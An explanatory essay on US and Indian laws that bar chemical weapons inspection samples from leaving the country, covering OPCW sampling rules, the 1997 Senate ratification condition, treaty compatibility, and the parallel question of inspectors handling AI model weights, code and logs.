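# Bans on taking inspection samples out of the inspected country, from chemical weapons to AI models

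## How chemical samples are taken, tested and sent abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they own. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and had 193 members at the end of 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Their weapons-related inspections alone numbered 3,518 by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research.

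The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors collect samples and send them to laboratories in other countries. A removal ban is a national rule that no sample or record taken in an inspection may leave the country. The United States and India both ban the removal of chemical samples. The US Senate attached the ban as a condition of ratification in 1997, and India imposed its ban by statute. These bans restrict a procedure that the treaty sets out in some detail, and their effect on an inspection depends on what inspectors could have done with the sample elsewhere.

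### The three Schedules

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon, however it was made, unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and keeps only types and quantities that fit that use. Inspectors can't look for everything toxic, so an annex gives them three lists, called Schedules. Jonathan Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, an overview from around 2007, explains that the Schedules are ranked by commercial use. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as mustard, sarin and VX, and some of their precursors (the ingredients used to make them). None of these has significant commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have commercial uses in small quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals in large ones. Plants that make listed chemicals above set thresholds must accept routine inspections, which are most intrusive for Schedule 1 and least for Schedule 3. Larger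 plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals are also subject to inspection, and Tucker estimated that 10 to 15 percent of them had equipment flexible enough to make warfare agents or precursors.

Markku Mesilaakso (2005), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis*, counted 57 entries in the Schedules, 15 of which are whole families of related molecules. In the same handbook, Stefan Mogl, then at the OPCW, estimated that the entry for VX and its relatives covers more than 200,000 possible compounds, and that one Schedule 2 entry covers millions. This breadth matters for sampling because an inspector at a commercial plant mostly wants to establish that no listed chemical is present beyond those the plant has declared. Confirming that a drum contains the declared chemical is much easier, since the analyst knows what to look for.

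### What inspectors may do with a sample

The rules on samples are in paragraphs 52 to 58 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which governs declarations, inspections and sampling under the Convention. The US government publishes the text online as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

Under paragraph 52, representatives of the host state (the country where the inspection takes place) or of the plant take the sample at the inspectors' request while the inspectors watch. The inspectors take it themselves only if both sides agreed to that beforehand. Under paragraph 53, samples are tested at the inspected site "where possible". The inspectors have a right to use approved equipment they bring, and they can also ask the host to run the test in their presence. The host state may keep portions of every sample or take duplicates, and it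 may attend the on-site analysis.

Bans on removing samples conflict with paragraph 55, which has the inspection team transfer samples for off-site analysis at OPCW-designated laboratories if it considers this necessary. "Off-site" only means away from the inspected place, so a designated laboratory inside the host state would qualify. But paragraph 56 leaves the choice among designated laboratories to the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, rather than to the host state. Paragraph 57 requires at least two of these laboratories to analyse any sample that goes off-site.

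The Director-General also has primary responsibility for the security, integrity and preservation of samples, and for protecting the confidentiality of those sent away for analysis. This includes certifying the laboratories, monitoring their quality control, and setting up what the annex calls a "stringent regime" for collecting, handling, transporting and analysing samples. The Technical Secretariat accounts for the samples, takes back any that the laboratories don't use, and includes the results in the final inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods used.

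Other clauses in Part II protect samples as they leave the country. Samples that inspectors carry are inviolable, subject to the Convention's provisions, and exempt from customs duties. The same protection applies in transit through third countries. Before leaving, the team gives the host a list of the samples it is taking off-site, and the host's representative countersigns it. Inspectors must respect local law, but "without prejudice to their privileges and immunities". A statute that stops a sample at the border appears hard to reconcile with that wording.

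It is less clear how far inspectors could insist on off-site analysis at a commercial plant. Under paragraph 66, the special rules for each type of inspection override the general rules. Mesilaakso writes that off-site analysis at Schedule 3 plants is for unresolved ambiguities and needs the host state's agreement. He also writes as though any sample, not just one from a Schedule 3 plant, needs that agreement before it is sent off-site, but paragraph 55 doesn't include this requirement.

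### Eight portions and a paper trail

Emily Dearing Crampton Flood of the OPCW laboratory in Rijswijk described the procedure in an OPCW account from about 2014. Samples are small: 250 millilitres of water, 250 grams of soil, 5 millilitres of an ordinary organic liquid, or 2.5 millilitres of a suspected warfare agent, which the inspection team dilutes at the collection point. The team splits the sample into eight portions. One goes to the host state as a reference, two are used for on-site analysis, and five are kept in case off-site analysis is needed. The team leader recommends to the Director-General whether it is.

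The way a sample is divided can vary. A bulletin for American plants, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), also allotted one portion to the host and two to on-site analysis, but it reserved four for off-site work and had the eighth held jointly by the host and inspectors. If the two sides later disagree about a result, they can retest the jointly held portion, and neither can easily accuse the other of tampering with it.

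Test results have little value without a chain of custody, the documented record of who held a sample, and under which seals, from collection to result. The OPCW has written instructions for this record and for destroying leftover material. It also has purpose-built containers that meet the rules for air freight. As Mogl described them in 2005, the smaller one could hold 10 grams of a pure substance or 400 grams of diluted material, and the larger one 350 millilitres of any material. The samples are labelled with codes, so the receiving laboratory doesn't know where they came from.

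A 2024 case followed most of this route, though it began with a request for help rather than a routine inspection. Ukraine asked the OPCW to look into an incident on 20 September near the village of Illinka, on the front line. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), the visiting team received three samples that Ukraine had collected: a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The team compared the metadata of Ukraine's digital files with its paper records and verified that the chain of custody had held. No OPCW inspector had seen Ukraine collect the samples, so the team relied entirely on Ukraine's records for that stage. The OPCW's own laboratory prepared the samples, and the Director-General chose two designated laboratories, which separately found the riot control agent CS. The OPCW issued the full report on 18 November, 59 days after the incident.

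### The portable instrument and the full laboratory

At a plant, the inspectors' main tool is a portable gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer. The chromatograph vaporises the sample and drives it through a long, thin column, where compounds separate because they travel at different speeds. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and records their masses, which form a distinctive pattern. Software searches for that pattern in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a reference library that contained data on more than 5,000 compounds by 2014. Before running a real sample, the analyst calibrates the machine with a known mixture and runs blanks of pure solvent to check for contamination that could cause a false detection.

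The equipment can detect listed chemicals at low concentrations. In 2006 the American bulletin gave its detection limit as 1 to 10 parts per million. It could show only that a chemical was present above that limit, not how much of it there was. A search also finds only compounds in the library, and a library of 5,000 is small compared with chemical families that contain hundreds of thousands. Plants can further restrict what the inspector sees by using software that hides unlisted chemicals. Tucker saw this as a loophole, because a government set on cheating would have every reason to make an agent that isn't on the lists.

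Then there is the weight. With its fume hood, preparation kit and shipping container, the set that Tucker described came to 1,500 kilograms, and inspectors often had to get it onto a domestic flight after an international one. (Lighter instruments were already on the market when he wrote.)

Mogl was wary of using the plant's own laboratory, even though it would avoid the freight. Inspectors who watch a host's chemist at work can't easily confirm that the software runs properly or that the bottles contain the right reagents. This is most difficult when they expect a negative result. In 2005 the OPCW routinely accepted host-run analysis under the host's own procedures only at sites that destroy chemical weapons, where the task is mainly to confirm an agent the host has already declared and to check that none of it remains in the waste stream.

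A full laboratory can run more kinds of test on the same few grams. A portable instrument of this type can handle only compounds that pass through its column as vapour, so field chemists have to convert some substances into another form first. Designated laboratories also have liquid chromatography, which separates compounds in solution, and nuclear magnetic resonance and infrared spectroscopy, which identify a molecule by its structure instead of its fragments. A false positive is much less likely when methods based on different physics agree. Dearing Crampton Flood counted false positives among the biggest problems in this work because wrongly accusing a state is so serious.

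Laboratories can also detect old and faint traces. Mesilaakso cites a painted metal fragment on which mass spectrometry found intact sarin four years after the contamination. Other methods detect signs of exposure in human samples. Investigations of alleged use also search for chemicals outside the Schedules, which routine inspections don't look for.

That reach might also worry a company, because a designated laboratory can detect chemicals that have nothing to do with the Convention. The laboratory is allowed to report only what is relevant to the purpose the OPCW has set, but it still has the sample, which might reveal details of a proprietary process. A coded label does little to hide where the sample came from if its contents are distinctive.

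### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in any member state can apply for designation. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, candidates usually take a competency test and then proficiency tests, in which they identify chemicals in samples the OPCW sends them. Designation for biomedical samples, such as blood, requires more sensitive instruments, as well as experience with biological material. Laboratories have to keep passing tests to stay on the list. In 2005 there were 18 designated laboratories. By the end of 2024, the OPCW counted 30 in 25 countries for environmental samples and 18 in 14 countries for biomedical samples, with some laboratories on both lists.

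The tests leave out some of the skills that make these laboratories useful. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2024), Daan Noort, the head of the OPCW Laboratory, told an expert group on chemical forensics in March 2024 that participants had to confirm whether a chemical was present, but not measure how much of it there was. Trace analysis was optional, and laboratories rarely attempted it. So designation is solid evidence that a laboratory can identify a listed chemical correctly, but weaker evidence that it can detect traces of an unlisted one. The OPCW was planning separate exercises to cover these gaps.

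### How often inspectors sample at industrial plants

The treaty requires inspectors to take samples at Schedule 2 plants to check for undeclared listed chemicals, and allows them to do so at Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants. In June 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that, in the treaty's first nine years, inspectors had taken samples at Schedule 2 plants only a few times, each time at the host state's request, and never at the other two kinds of plant.

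Several governments claimed that sampling at Schedule 2 plants was voluntary, or only for clearing up an anomaly. Tucker found no legal basis for this. Britain allowed sampling and urged other governments to do the same. Garrity Baker of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, told Tucker that industry worried an analysis could reveal a product's composition and how the company makes it, and that these details could reach competitors. Tucker thought the fear exaggerated, because the OPCW had handled large amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. But that record was based almost entirely on paperwork, and inspectors had taken almost none of the samples that Baker was worried about.

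On 1 July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial of sampling at Schedule 2 plants. Sampling continued after the trial but never became common, according to the OPCW's figures for the decade to 2024.

| Year | Industry inspections | With sampling and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
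| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |

In total, inspectors took samples in 55 of 1,923 inspections, a little under 3 percent. The pandemic explains part of the decline, but the number of inspections with sampling had already dropped from 11 to 6 by 2019, while total inspections stayed level. In 2022 and 2023, inspectors were again visiting many plants but took almost no samples. Sampling is optional at most of the plants visited, so the overall percentage is a slightly unfair measure. But sampling was also uncommon at Schedule 2 sites, where the treaty makes it mandatory. Inspectors visited 42 of these sites in 2024, and even if all six inspections with sampling took place there, six out of seven visits included no sampling.

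Before 2013, no sample from a routine industry inspection had gone to an off-site laboratory. Noort told the expert group that until then the designated laboratories had received only test material, never an authentic sample of any kind. That changed with the use of chemical weapons in Syria, and the missions he named as the reason were all special investigations rather than routine inspections.

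The evidence for the years since 2013 is thinner. The OPCW's report for 2024 describes off-site analysis for Ukraine but mentions none in its pages on industry. It also states that the year's 200 industry inspections recorded no "uncertainties", although 11 left issues for further attention. If off-site analysis of plant samples is meant for doubts that the portable instrument can't settle, there may have been little need for it. An annual report might not mention every case, so a routine sample may have been sent abroad since 2013, but if so, this was rare.

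The samples known to have been sent abroad come from investigations. The OPCW (2026) reports that its teams in Syria visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026 and collected 15 samples at three of them. One location had already produced a sample with traces of a warfare agent in August 2025, so the team went back for four more, to be analysed at designated laboratories. A ban on removing samples therefore has little effect on routine inspections of ordinary plants. It hampers inspectors mainly in investigations, when someone suspects a violation and others dispute it.

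### The same question for AI models

Inspectors checking a country's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence would want model weights, code and logs rather than chemical samples. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Code means the programs that train and operate the model. Logs are automatic records of computer activity, such as which job ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors could carry any of these across a border on a drive, and a host state could forbid it, as the United States does for a vial of solvent. Unlike a vial, which holds a few millilitres of a plant's output, a copy of the weights is the entire product. The question for AI is what inspectors could still establish, and whose equipment they would have to trust, if all three had to stay in the host state.

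## The United States condition of 1997 and the law that followed

The American ban on removing samples began as one of 28 conditions that the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention when it approved ratification in April 1997. Congress wrote the same rule into a statute in October 1998, and it is still law. The Senate's resolution gives no reason for the ban. It was most likely a response to the April 1997 hearings, where opponents of the treaty argued that a little soil or water could reveal a company's process or a classified formula.

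### A package of 28 conditions

The United States signed the Convention in January 1993, but a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Supporters had planned a vote for September 1996 but postponed it because they weren't sure of winning, according to an issue brief by the Congressional Research Service. They then faced a deadline of 29 April 1997, when the Convention would come into force with or without the United States. If the country had not joined by then, its chemical companies would face the treaty's trade restrictions on non-members.

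Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "dangerously flawed". The White House bargained with him and other senators over the terms of approval, and the resulting resolution had 33 proposed conditions. The negotiators had agreed on 28, and a procedural deal protected those from amendment. The other five went to the floor still in dispute. One would have kept the United States out of the treaty until Russia ratified it, and another until countries such as Libya and North Korea did.

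Debate opened on 23 April, after the Senate had taken the treaty from the committee. That afternoon senators adopted the 28 agreed conditions as a block, so they never voted on the sample ban by itself (Congressional Record, 1997). The Senate rejected all five disputed conditions, then approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

The ban seems to have been a late addition to the package. The appendix to the Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record contains an earlier draft of 23 conditions. None of them deals with samples, and number 18 is a finding about terrorism. The final resolution covers five subjects that the draft doesn't: samples, confidential business information, search warrants, riot control agents and a cap on American dues. The first three had come up as grievances on 15 April, at a committee hearing on the treaty's effects on American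 companies. Someone had evidently proposed keeping the analysis in the country by then, because a business lobbyist told the committee that day that it wouldn't be enough.

### From a promise to a statute

Condition 18 of the U.S. Senate's resolution (1997) required the President to certify, before ratifying, that "no sample collected in the United States pursuant to the Convention" would be "transferred for analysis to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". Bill Clinton certified this in the same words on 25 April, in a message to Congress (White House, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 1997).

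Condition 18 allows no exceptions, whereas Condition 5, which restricts the intelligence that the United States may share with the OPCW, lets the Director of Central Intelligence waive its requirements case by case. But Condition 18 applies only to sending samples to laboratories abroad. Inspectors can still analyse a sample at the plant or at a laboratory elsewhere in the United States, and they can take the resulting data home.

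A certification is a formal statement by the President to the Senate. The resolution calls its conditions "binding upon the President", but Condition 18 has no penalty for breaking the promise. Condition 16 does have a penalty, which applies to the OPCW. If an OPCW official wilfully leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, and the Director-General doesn't waive that official's immunity, the United States withholds half of its regular contribution until the matter is resolved. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement all 28 conditions "without prejudice" to his constitutional authorities, which include carrying out treaties. A later president who wanted to send a sample abroad might have relied on that caveat.

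The statute makes this much harder, because a president can't set aside an act of Congress by reinterpreting a promise. During the ratification debate, a supporter of the treaty expected the implementing bill to reach the Senate floor the next month, and the Senate did pass a bill, S. 610, in 1997. But the act became law only on 21 October 1998, 18 months after the debate, as part of an omnibus spending act.

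The ban is the last sentence of section 6724(f)(1) in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which prohibits transferring any sample collected in an inspection under the act to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The rest of that paragraph helps inspectors get samples. The director of the US National Authority, the government body that deals with the OPCW, may require a plant to provide a sample, and the plant's owner or manager decides who takes it.

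That last qualification makes the statute slightly narrower than the condition, which covers any sample collected under the Convention. If American officials collected samples themselves after a chemical attack in the United States and asked the OPCW for help, as Ukraine did in 2024, no inspection under the act would have taken place. The statute therefore might not apply, though the President's certification still might.

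Congress could repeal the statutory ban by passing a bill that the President signs, or by overriding his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Repeal alone would leave Condition 18 in place. Condition 24 of the same resolution reaffirms a principle that the Senate adopted in 1988 with a missile treaty. According to the hearing appendix, this means an understanding shared by the President and the Senate when a treaty is approved can change only through a later agreement that the Senate approves, or through a statute. A repeal bill that also released the President from his certification would therefore probably remove both the ban and the condition.

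Congress has shown no sign of wanting to relax the ban. It amended section 6724 in 2001 to cover contractors who accompany inspectors at government sites, but left the ban unchanged. The text may contain one gap, because the section's procedures apply "except where other procedures are provided in a facility agreement", which is the document that sets the ground rules for inspecting a particular site. A lawyer could argue that a facility agreement might permit analysis abroad. That argument would be hard to sustain because the ban is worded absolutely, and the government would be signing an agreement that contradicted its certification to the Senate.

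### What a sample could give away

At the hearing on 15 April, Helms warned that foreign inspectors would question employees and remove samples from American plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty, but Helms pointed out that it had only 191 member companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1997) that small companies might have more to lose from inspections than large ones. Large companies mostly make bulk chemicals by methods that anyone can license or look up, and they compete on scale, location and the cost of raw materials. A company like his makes small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it developed itself, and it has little else to protect it from competitors. An inspector who watched one of its reactors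 could learn the ingredients, catalysts, temperatures and reaction times.

Johnson was talking about observation. The evidence on samples came from Kathleen Bailey, a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in California. Bailey, who was speaking in a personal capacity, quoted at length from a paper by Ray McGuire, a Livermore chemist, on mock inspections that the US government had carried out.

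In an early experiment, the team collected soil and water only from outside buildings where workers made rocket propellant, at distances of a few feet to a few metres. Livermore then analysed the samples for organic and inorganic substances. The chemists couldn't reconstruct exact formulas, but they could easily tell that the site made propellant and, in most instances, whether it was for strategic or tactical rockets. They also identified key ingredients of some classified formulas, including oxidisers, energetic binders and the additives that control how fast the propellant burns.

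McGuire described three further collections. One used wipes from machinery and the insides of buildings, and the others used soil and waste water from just outside. The analysts also used gamma-ray spectroscopy, which detects radioactive materials. They worked out which materials the sites were processing and some details of how the processing was done.

The team also went to two commercial chemical plants. At one, it could still tell, at least three weeks after production stopped, that the plant had made a batch of a certain chemical. McGuire conceded that this information might have little commercial value. The findings at the second plant were more worrying. From soil and water collected outside the buildings, the team identified the product and some details of the process, such as the intermediate chemicals and the reducing agents. It used only a gas chromatograph/mass spectrometer, the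 type of instrument that OPCW inspectors bring with them.

These results make the fear of losing secrets hard to dismiss, but they're difficult to check because Bailey's extract gives no sample numbers or concentrations and large parts of the work were classified. McGuire acknowledged that many of the techniques used at the military sites "would not be germane" to inspections under the Convention. The experiments also measured only what chemists could find out. A designated laboratory faces limits on what it may report, though these don't help if the laboratory is dishonest.

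The propellant results support the ban better than the results from industry. At the military sites, chemists had to combine several methods to reach the sensitive information. A foreign laboratory could do that, but an inspector with one portable instrument couldn't, so keeping the samples in the country would protect the information. At the second chemical plant, the portable type of instrument was enough to reveal it. Unless the instrument's software hid everything except listed chemicals, inspectors could learn the same things on-site, and a ban on foreign analysis wouldn't prevent that.

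Laboratory methods have improved since then. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes impurity profiling, a technique that uses a sample's impurities to link it to a production process or an ingredient. Scientists are developing it to trace chemical weapons to their source. The same information could be useful to a competitor, so it would be hard to let investigators use the technique without exposing companies to some risk.

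Bailey also described ways around a ban. Research at Livermore found that residue stays inside an instrument even after thorough cleaning, so someone could analyse it later in another country. To prevent this, the plant would have to buy and keep every component that had touched the sample, at about $15,000 per inspection. An inspector could also secretly wipe a surface with a handkerchief, or collect air in a vial disguised as a ballpoint pen. Kevin Kearns, president of the United States Business and Industrial Council, a lobby group for smaller manufacturers, similarly argued that analysing all samples in the United States was "not the answer", because corrupt governments would obtain them covertly.

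If they were right, the ban stops only the open transfer of samples. It could still be useful, because a spy who collects material on a handkerchief gets only traces and risks being caught, while an official sample is a measured quantity from a precisely recorded location that the inspector chose.

Other conditions in the resolution suggest that senators distrusted the laboratories in particular. Condition 3 called for annual checks on how the Director-General supervises designated laboratories. Condition 5 put those laboratories under the same limits on American intelligence as the OPCW itself. But the penalty in Condition 16 covered leaks by OPCW officers and employees, and a chemist at a foreign designated laboratory is normally neither. If that chemist sold a company's secrets, the company would have had to seek a remedy in another country's courts. Keeping the sample in an American laboratory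 means the people handling it are under American law. This is perhaps the best practical reason for the ban, although there is no sign that senators spelled it out.

### Whether the treaty permits the ban

A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for itself. Article XXII of the Convention forbids reservations to the treaty's articles but allows reservations to its annexes unless they are incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The sampling rules are in the Verification Annex, so a reservation about samples isn't automatically invalid.

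Condition 18 required the President to make a promise to the Senate. It is not by itself a reservation, because a promise from one branch of the American government to another can't change what the country owes other states. The White House message mentions notifying the other members only in connection with Condition 1, and that notice concerned the Senate's claim to a constitutional right to attach reservations despite Article XXII. According to the official summary, Condition 1 asserted this right without exercising it.

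The ban's standing under the treaty therefore depends on whether the United States also declared the ban to the other members when it ratified. If it made no such declaration, paragraph 55 of the annex applies to the United States in full. If it did, the declaration would probably count as a reservation, whatever the government called it, and its validity would depend on whether it defeats the Convention's purpose.

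The ban's defenders could reasonably argue that it is compatible with paragraph 55, which doesn't require the laboratories to be abroad. If two American laboratories are designated, inspectors can have an American sample analysed off-site without breaking either the treaty or American law. But the ban conflicts with paragraph 56, under which the Director-General chooses the laboratories. He can respect the ban only by choosing American ones, so the host state in effect makes the choice for him.

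The case against the ban is stronger when a sample matters most. Off-site analysis is meant to settle a doubt in a way that other countries will accept. If the United States had fewer than two designated laboratories, the ban would make lawful off-site analysis impossible. Even with two, it would prevent the Director-General from using a foreign laboratory when the American government itself was accused. A ban with no exceptions for such cases looks much harder to reconcile with a treaty built on international inspection.

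American courts would still apply the statute, because they follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. Under international law, though, a state can't use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. An American official could therefore be legally obliged to stop a sample at the airport even if that put the United States in breach of the Convention.

### An ambiguous result at an American plant

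American plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals can undergo routine inspections, but there are few such plants. Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, expected the Schedule 2 rules to cover fewer than 35 facilities.

The National Authority notifies the owner in writing, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. If the owner refuses entry, the government must get an administrative warrant from a judge. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, and the act keeps federal environmental and workplace-safety officials away. (Sterling Chemicals had told the Senate committee that it feared these officials would use the visit to look for violations of their own rules.)

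The inspectors ask for a sample, and the plant's staff take it while the inspectors watch. The portable instrument shows the declared chemical, as expected, but also a small extra peak near the detection limit. The software finds a weak match between that peak and another listed chemical, which the plant hasn't declared. The peak might come from a trace of something illicit or from a harmless by-product with a similar pattern of fragments.

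The team first tries to settle the matter at the plant. It runs another blank to rule out contamination and tests the second on-site portion. It can also ask the plant to run its own analysis under observation, or look at production records, although the act bars access to research data unless the Convention requires it. One of these steps would probably explain the peak in most cases.

If the match remains doubtful, the team leader can recommend off-site analysis to the Director-General. He could send portions of a sample taken in another country to any two designated laboratories, but if the sample was taken in the United States, he can lawfully use only designated laboratories there.

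Few countries have the two laboratories that the treaty requires. The 30 laboratories designated for environmental samples at the end of 2024 were spread over 25 countries, so at least 20 countries had only one. The United States has been an exception, with two OPCW-designated laboratories, the Army's at Edgewood in Maryland and the one at Lawrence Livermore. It can meet the requirement only while both are designated, so it falls short if either fails its proficiency tests.

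With both laboratories available, the OPCW can send each a sealed portion of the sample. It only has to change where the sample is prepared. Its own laboratory in the Netherlands usually prepares samples before they go to the designated laboratories, as it did in the Ukrainian case. The OPCW can't send an American sample there, because that would probably count as a transfer to a foreign laboratory for analysis. OPCW chemists could instead travel to the United States and prepare the sample there.

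The ban restricts only samples leaving the country, so inspectors could also bring in test material. The OPCW could mix the plant's portions with coded controls whose contents only it knows. If a laboratory missed a listed chemical in a control, or reported one in a blank, the OPCW would know that something was wrong. The codes would be less useful for hiding the origin of the real sample, since laboratory staff at Edgewood could easily guess that it came from an American plant.

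If the two laboratories agree, their results go into the final inspection report. The raw measurements can also go to The Hague, where chemists from other countries can check how the Americans interpreted them. This makes up for part of what is lost under the ban, since those chemists can spot a misread spectrum. But they can't tell from the data alone whether the tested material came from the plant. To establish that, the OPCW needs an unbroken chain of custody and preferably an inspector present during the analysis.

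If the two laboratories disagree, the inspectors have no good way to resolve it, because a third American laboratory may not be available. If one of the two has lost its designation, the inspectors can't start the laboratory analysis, because paragraph 57 requires two laboratories. They could continue testing on-site, leave the question open in their report, or keep the sealed portions in the United States until a second laboratory qualifies. Waiting would delay the result, and some chemicals break down in storage.

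Both American laboratories also belong to the federal government. This would hardly matter in a dispute over a trace impurity at a private plant, but if another member accused the US Army of making a nerve agent, an Army laboratory would supply half of the evidence. A negative result would then convince few of the accusers, however carefully the chemists had worked.

### The argument over the ban

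Amy Smithson, an American specialist in chemical arms control, criticised the ban on taking samples out of the country in "Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998). She predicted that the exceptions the United States had made for itself would "ultimately backfire" when other countries refused an American request for a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection that one member demands of another) or stopped inspectors from having a sample analysed off-site. The United States had more reason than most countries to worry about secret weapons programmes abroad, so it had more to lose if others copied its exceptions.

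The Senate had heard a similar argument in April 1997 about Condition 31, which would have made the United States reject all inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had violated American non-proliferation law. A supporter of the treaty warned, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997), that other countries would retaliate by refusing all American inspectors. He proposed dealing with untrustworthy inspectors individually, which the Convention already allowed. The Senate rejected Condition 31 but approved the sample ban with the agreed conditions, although the ban invites retaliation in much the same way.

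The resolution was inconsistent on this point. Condition 10 required the President to report each year on what he had done to start challenge inspections of countries that broke the treaty. The senators wanted thorough inspections abroad, but the ban gave any government facing one a precedent for refusing to let samples leave the country.

Defenders of the ban could answer that the damage from a lost secret is certain and permanent, while other countries may not copy the ban. They could add that a determined cheat would find an excuse to obstruct inspectors even without an American example. The second point is partly right, but the example still helps a government looking for an excuse, because it can cite the United States to present its refusal as normal practice, and American diplomats are badly placed to object.

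Supporters of the treaty also thought that other rules already covered the risk the ban guarded against. The senator who spoke against Condition 31 listed several of these rules: plants could cover equipment, put papers away, and limit how many inspectors entered an area and for how long, and employees didn't have to answer irrelevant questions. Jonathan Tucker later pointed to the OPCW's good record on confidentiality. Neither argument fully addresses McGuire's results, because covering a reactor doesn't remove its chemicals from the soil outside, and the OPCW's record included almost no samples from industry.

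The ban has probably never stopped an analysis. Until 2013, no sample from a routine industry inspection in any country had gone to an off-site laboratory, so the ban had no such practice to interrupt in the treaty's first 16 years. On-site sampling has remained rare since then. No member requested a challenge inspection in any country in the treaty's first 25 years. If a member requested one in the United States, the 1998 act would let the President refuse it on national security grounds before anyone took a sample.

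An empty record is weak evidence that the ban is harmless, because inspectors who know that American law forbids foreign analysis have little reason to request it, and annual reports would not show requests that were never made. The ban might also have influenced decisions before any inspection began. A government considering a challenge inspection of an American site would know that American laboratories would do all the off-site testing, even if the President let the inspectors in.

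## India's law and the question of who else followed

Smithson predicted in 1998 that other countries would use the American exceptions against the United States. Two years later, India's Parliament banned taking chemical samples out of the country, in almost the same words as the American law. India is the clearest case of a country following the American example, and there is little evidence that others did.

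### One sentence in section 19

India ratified the Convention on 3 September 1996, seven months before the US Senate adopted Condition 18. Its implementing law, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000), dates from 26 August 2000, but almost all of it came into force only on 1 July 2005.

Section 19 of the act lets inspectors in India interview staff, demand records, photograph a building if a question about it remains open, and draw samples and analyse them on-site. Sub-section (7), which India's National Authority (NACWC) publishes in the chapter *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, bars any sample they draw from being "sent for analysis in any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". The American condition similarly bars samples from being "transferred for analysis to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States".

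India's ban covers challenge inspections, which sub-section (2) provides for. Sub-section (5) gives "every Inspector or Inspection Team" the right to draw samples, and the ban applies to any sample drawn under that right. The ban covers places that hold chemical weapons as well as ordinary plants. The American statute is similarly broad and applies to any sample collected in an inspection under the 1998 act. Neither law stops inspectors from taking their measurements out of the country.

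The American procedures do not apply where a facility agreement provides for different ones, which gives lawyers a possible argument against the American ban. Section 19 of India's law has no such exception, but it may have a larger gap. It covers samples drawn "by an Inspector or Inspection Team", while under the Convention the host's or the plant's own staff normally take the sample as inspectors watch. Read literally, the ban would miss most samples. An Indian court would probably treat a sample taken at the inspectors' request as one that they drew, because otherwise the sub-section would have almost no effect. The American wording avoids the problem by covering any sample collected in an inspection, whoever takes it.

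India's ban is also easier to repeal, because Parliament could lift it by deleting one sentence. The Cabinet ratifies treaties in India, so ratification did not have to meet a legislative condition. The US ban rests on the President's certification to the Senate as well as on a statute.

### A treaty with the force of law

Section 3 of the same act gives the Convention's provisions, as set out in an appendix, "the force of law in India", regardless of any other law. The appendix seems to include at least part of the Verification Annex. *Section 70 in The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000), a page on the legal database Indian Kanoon, reproduces an annex paragraph about inspectors at destruction facilities as part of the act. If the appendix also contains the general sampling rules, section 3 gives inspectors a right to send samples to designated laboratories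 chosen by the Director-General, and section 19 removes part of that right.

Section 19 would probably prevail over the Convention. The Convention overrides "any other law", but section 19 is part of the same act, so it isn't another law. Courts in the common-law tradition also tend to prefer the body of an act to its appendix, and a specific rule to a general one. An Indian judge might try to give effect to both by holding that inspectors can send samples off-site, but only to laboratories in India. Like the American ban, that reading would still restrict the Director-General's choice of laboratories.

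Section 19 also contradicts itself. Sub-section (6) grants inspectors the privileges and immunities in Part II of the annex, which make the samples they carry inviolable, but sub-section (7) forbids taking samples out of India. If an inspector arrived at Delhi airport with a sealed sample container bound for The Hague, an official would have to either violate that immunity by opening or seizing it, or allow the sample to leave the country despite the ban.

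As with the American ban, domestic law doesn't excuse India from its duties to other members. Patel (2015), in *The state practice of India and the development of international law*, makes the same argument about section 4 of the act, which lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. Patel argues that these interests can't override the treaty's obligations once a country has accepted them. That objection also applies to the sample ban.

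### What Parliament discussed

The lower house, the Lok Sabha, debated and passed the bill on 16 August 2000. According to the transcript, *Discussion on the Chemical Weapons Convention Bill, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000), nobody mentioned the sample ban. The chair put clauses 12 to 38, including the ban in clause 19, to the house together, and members approved them without discussion.
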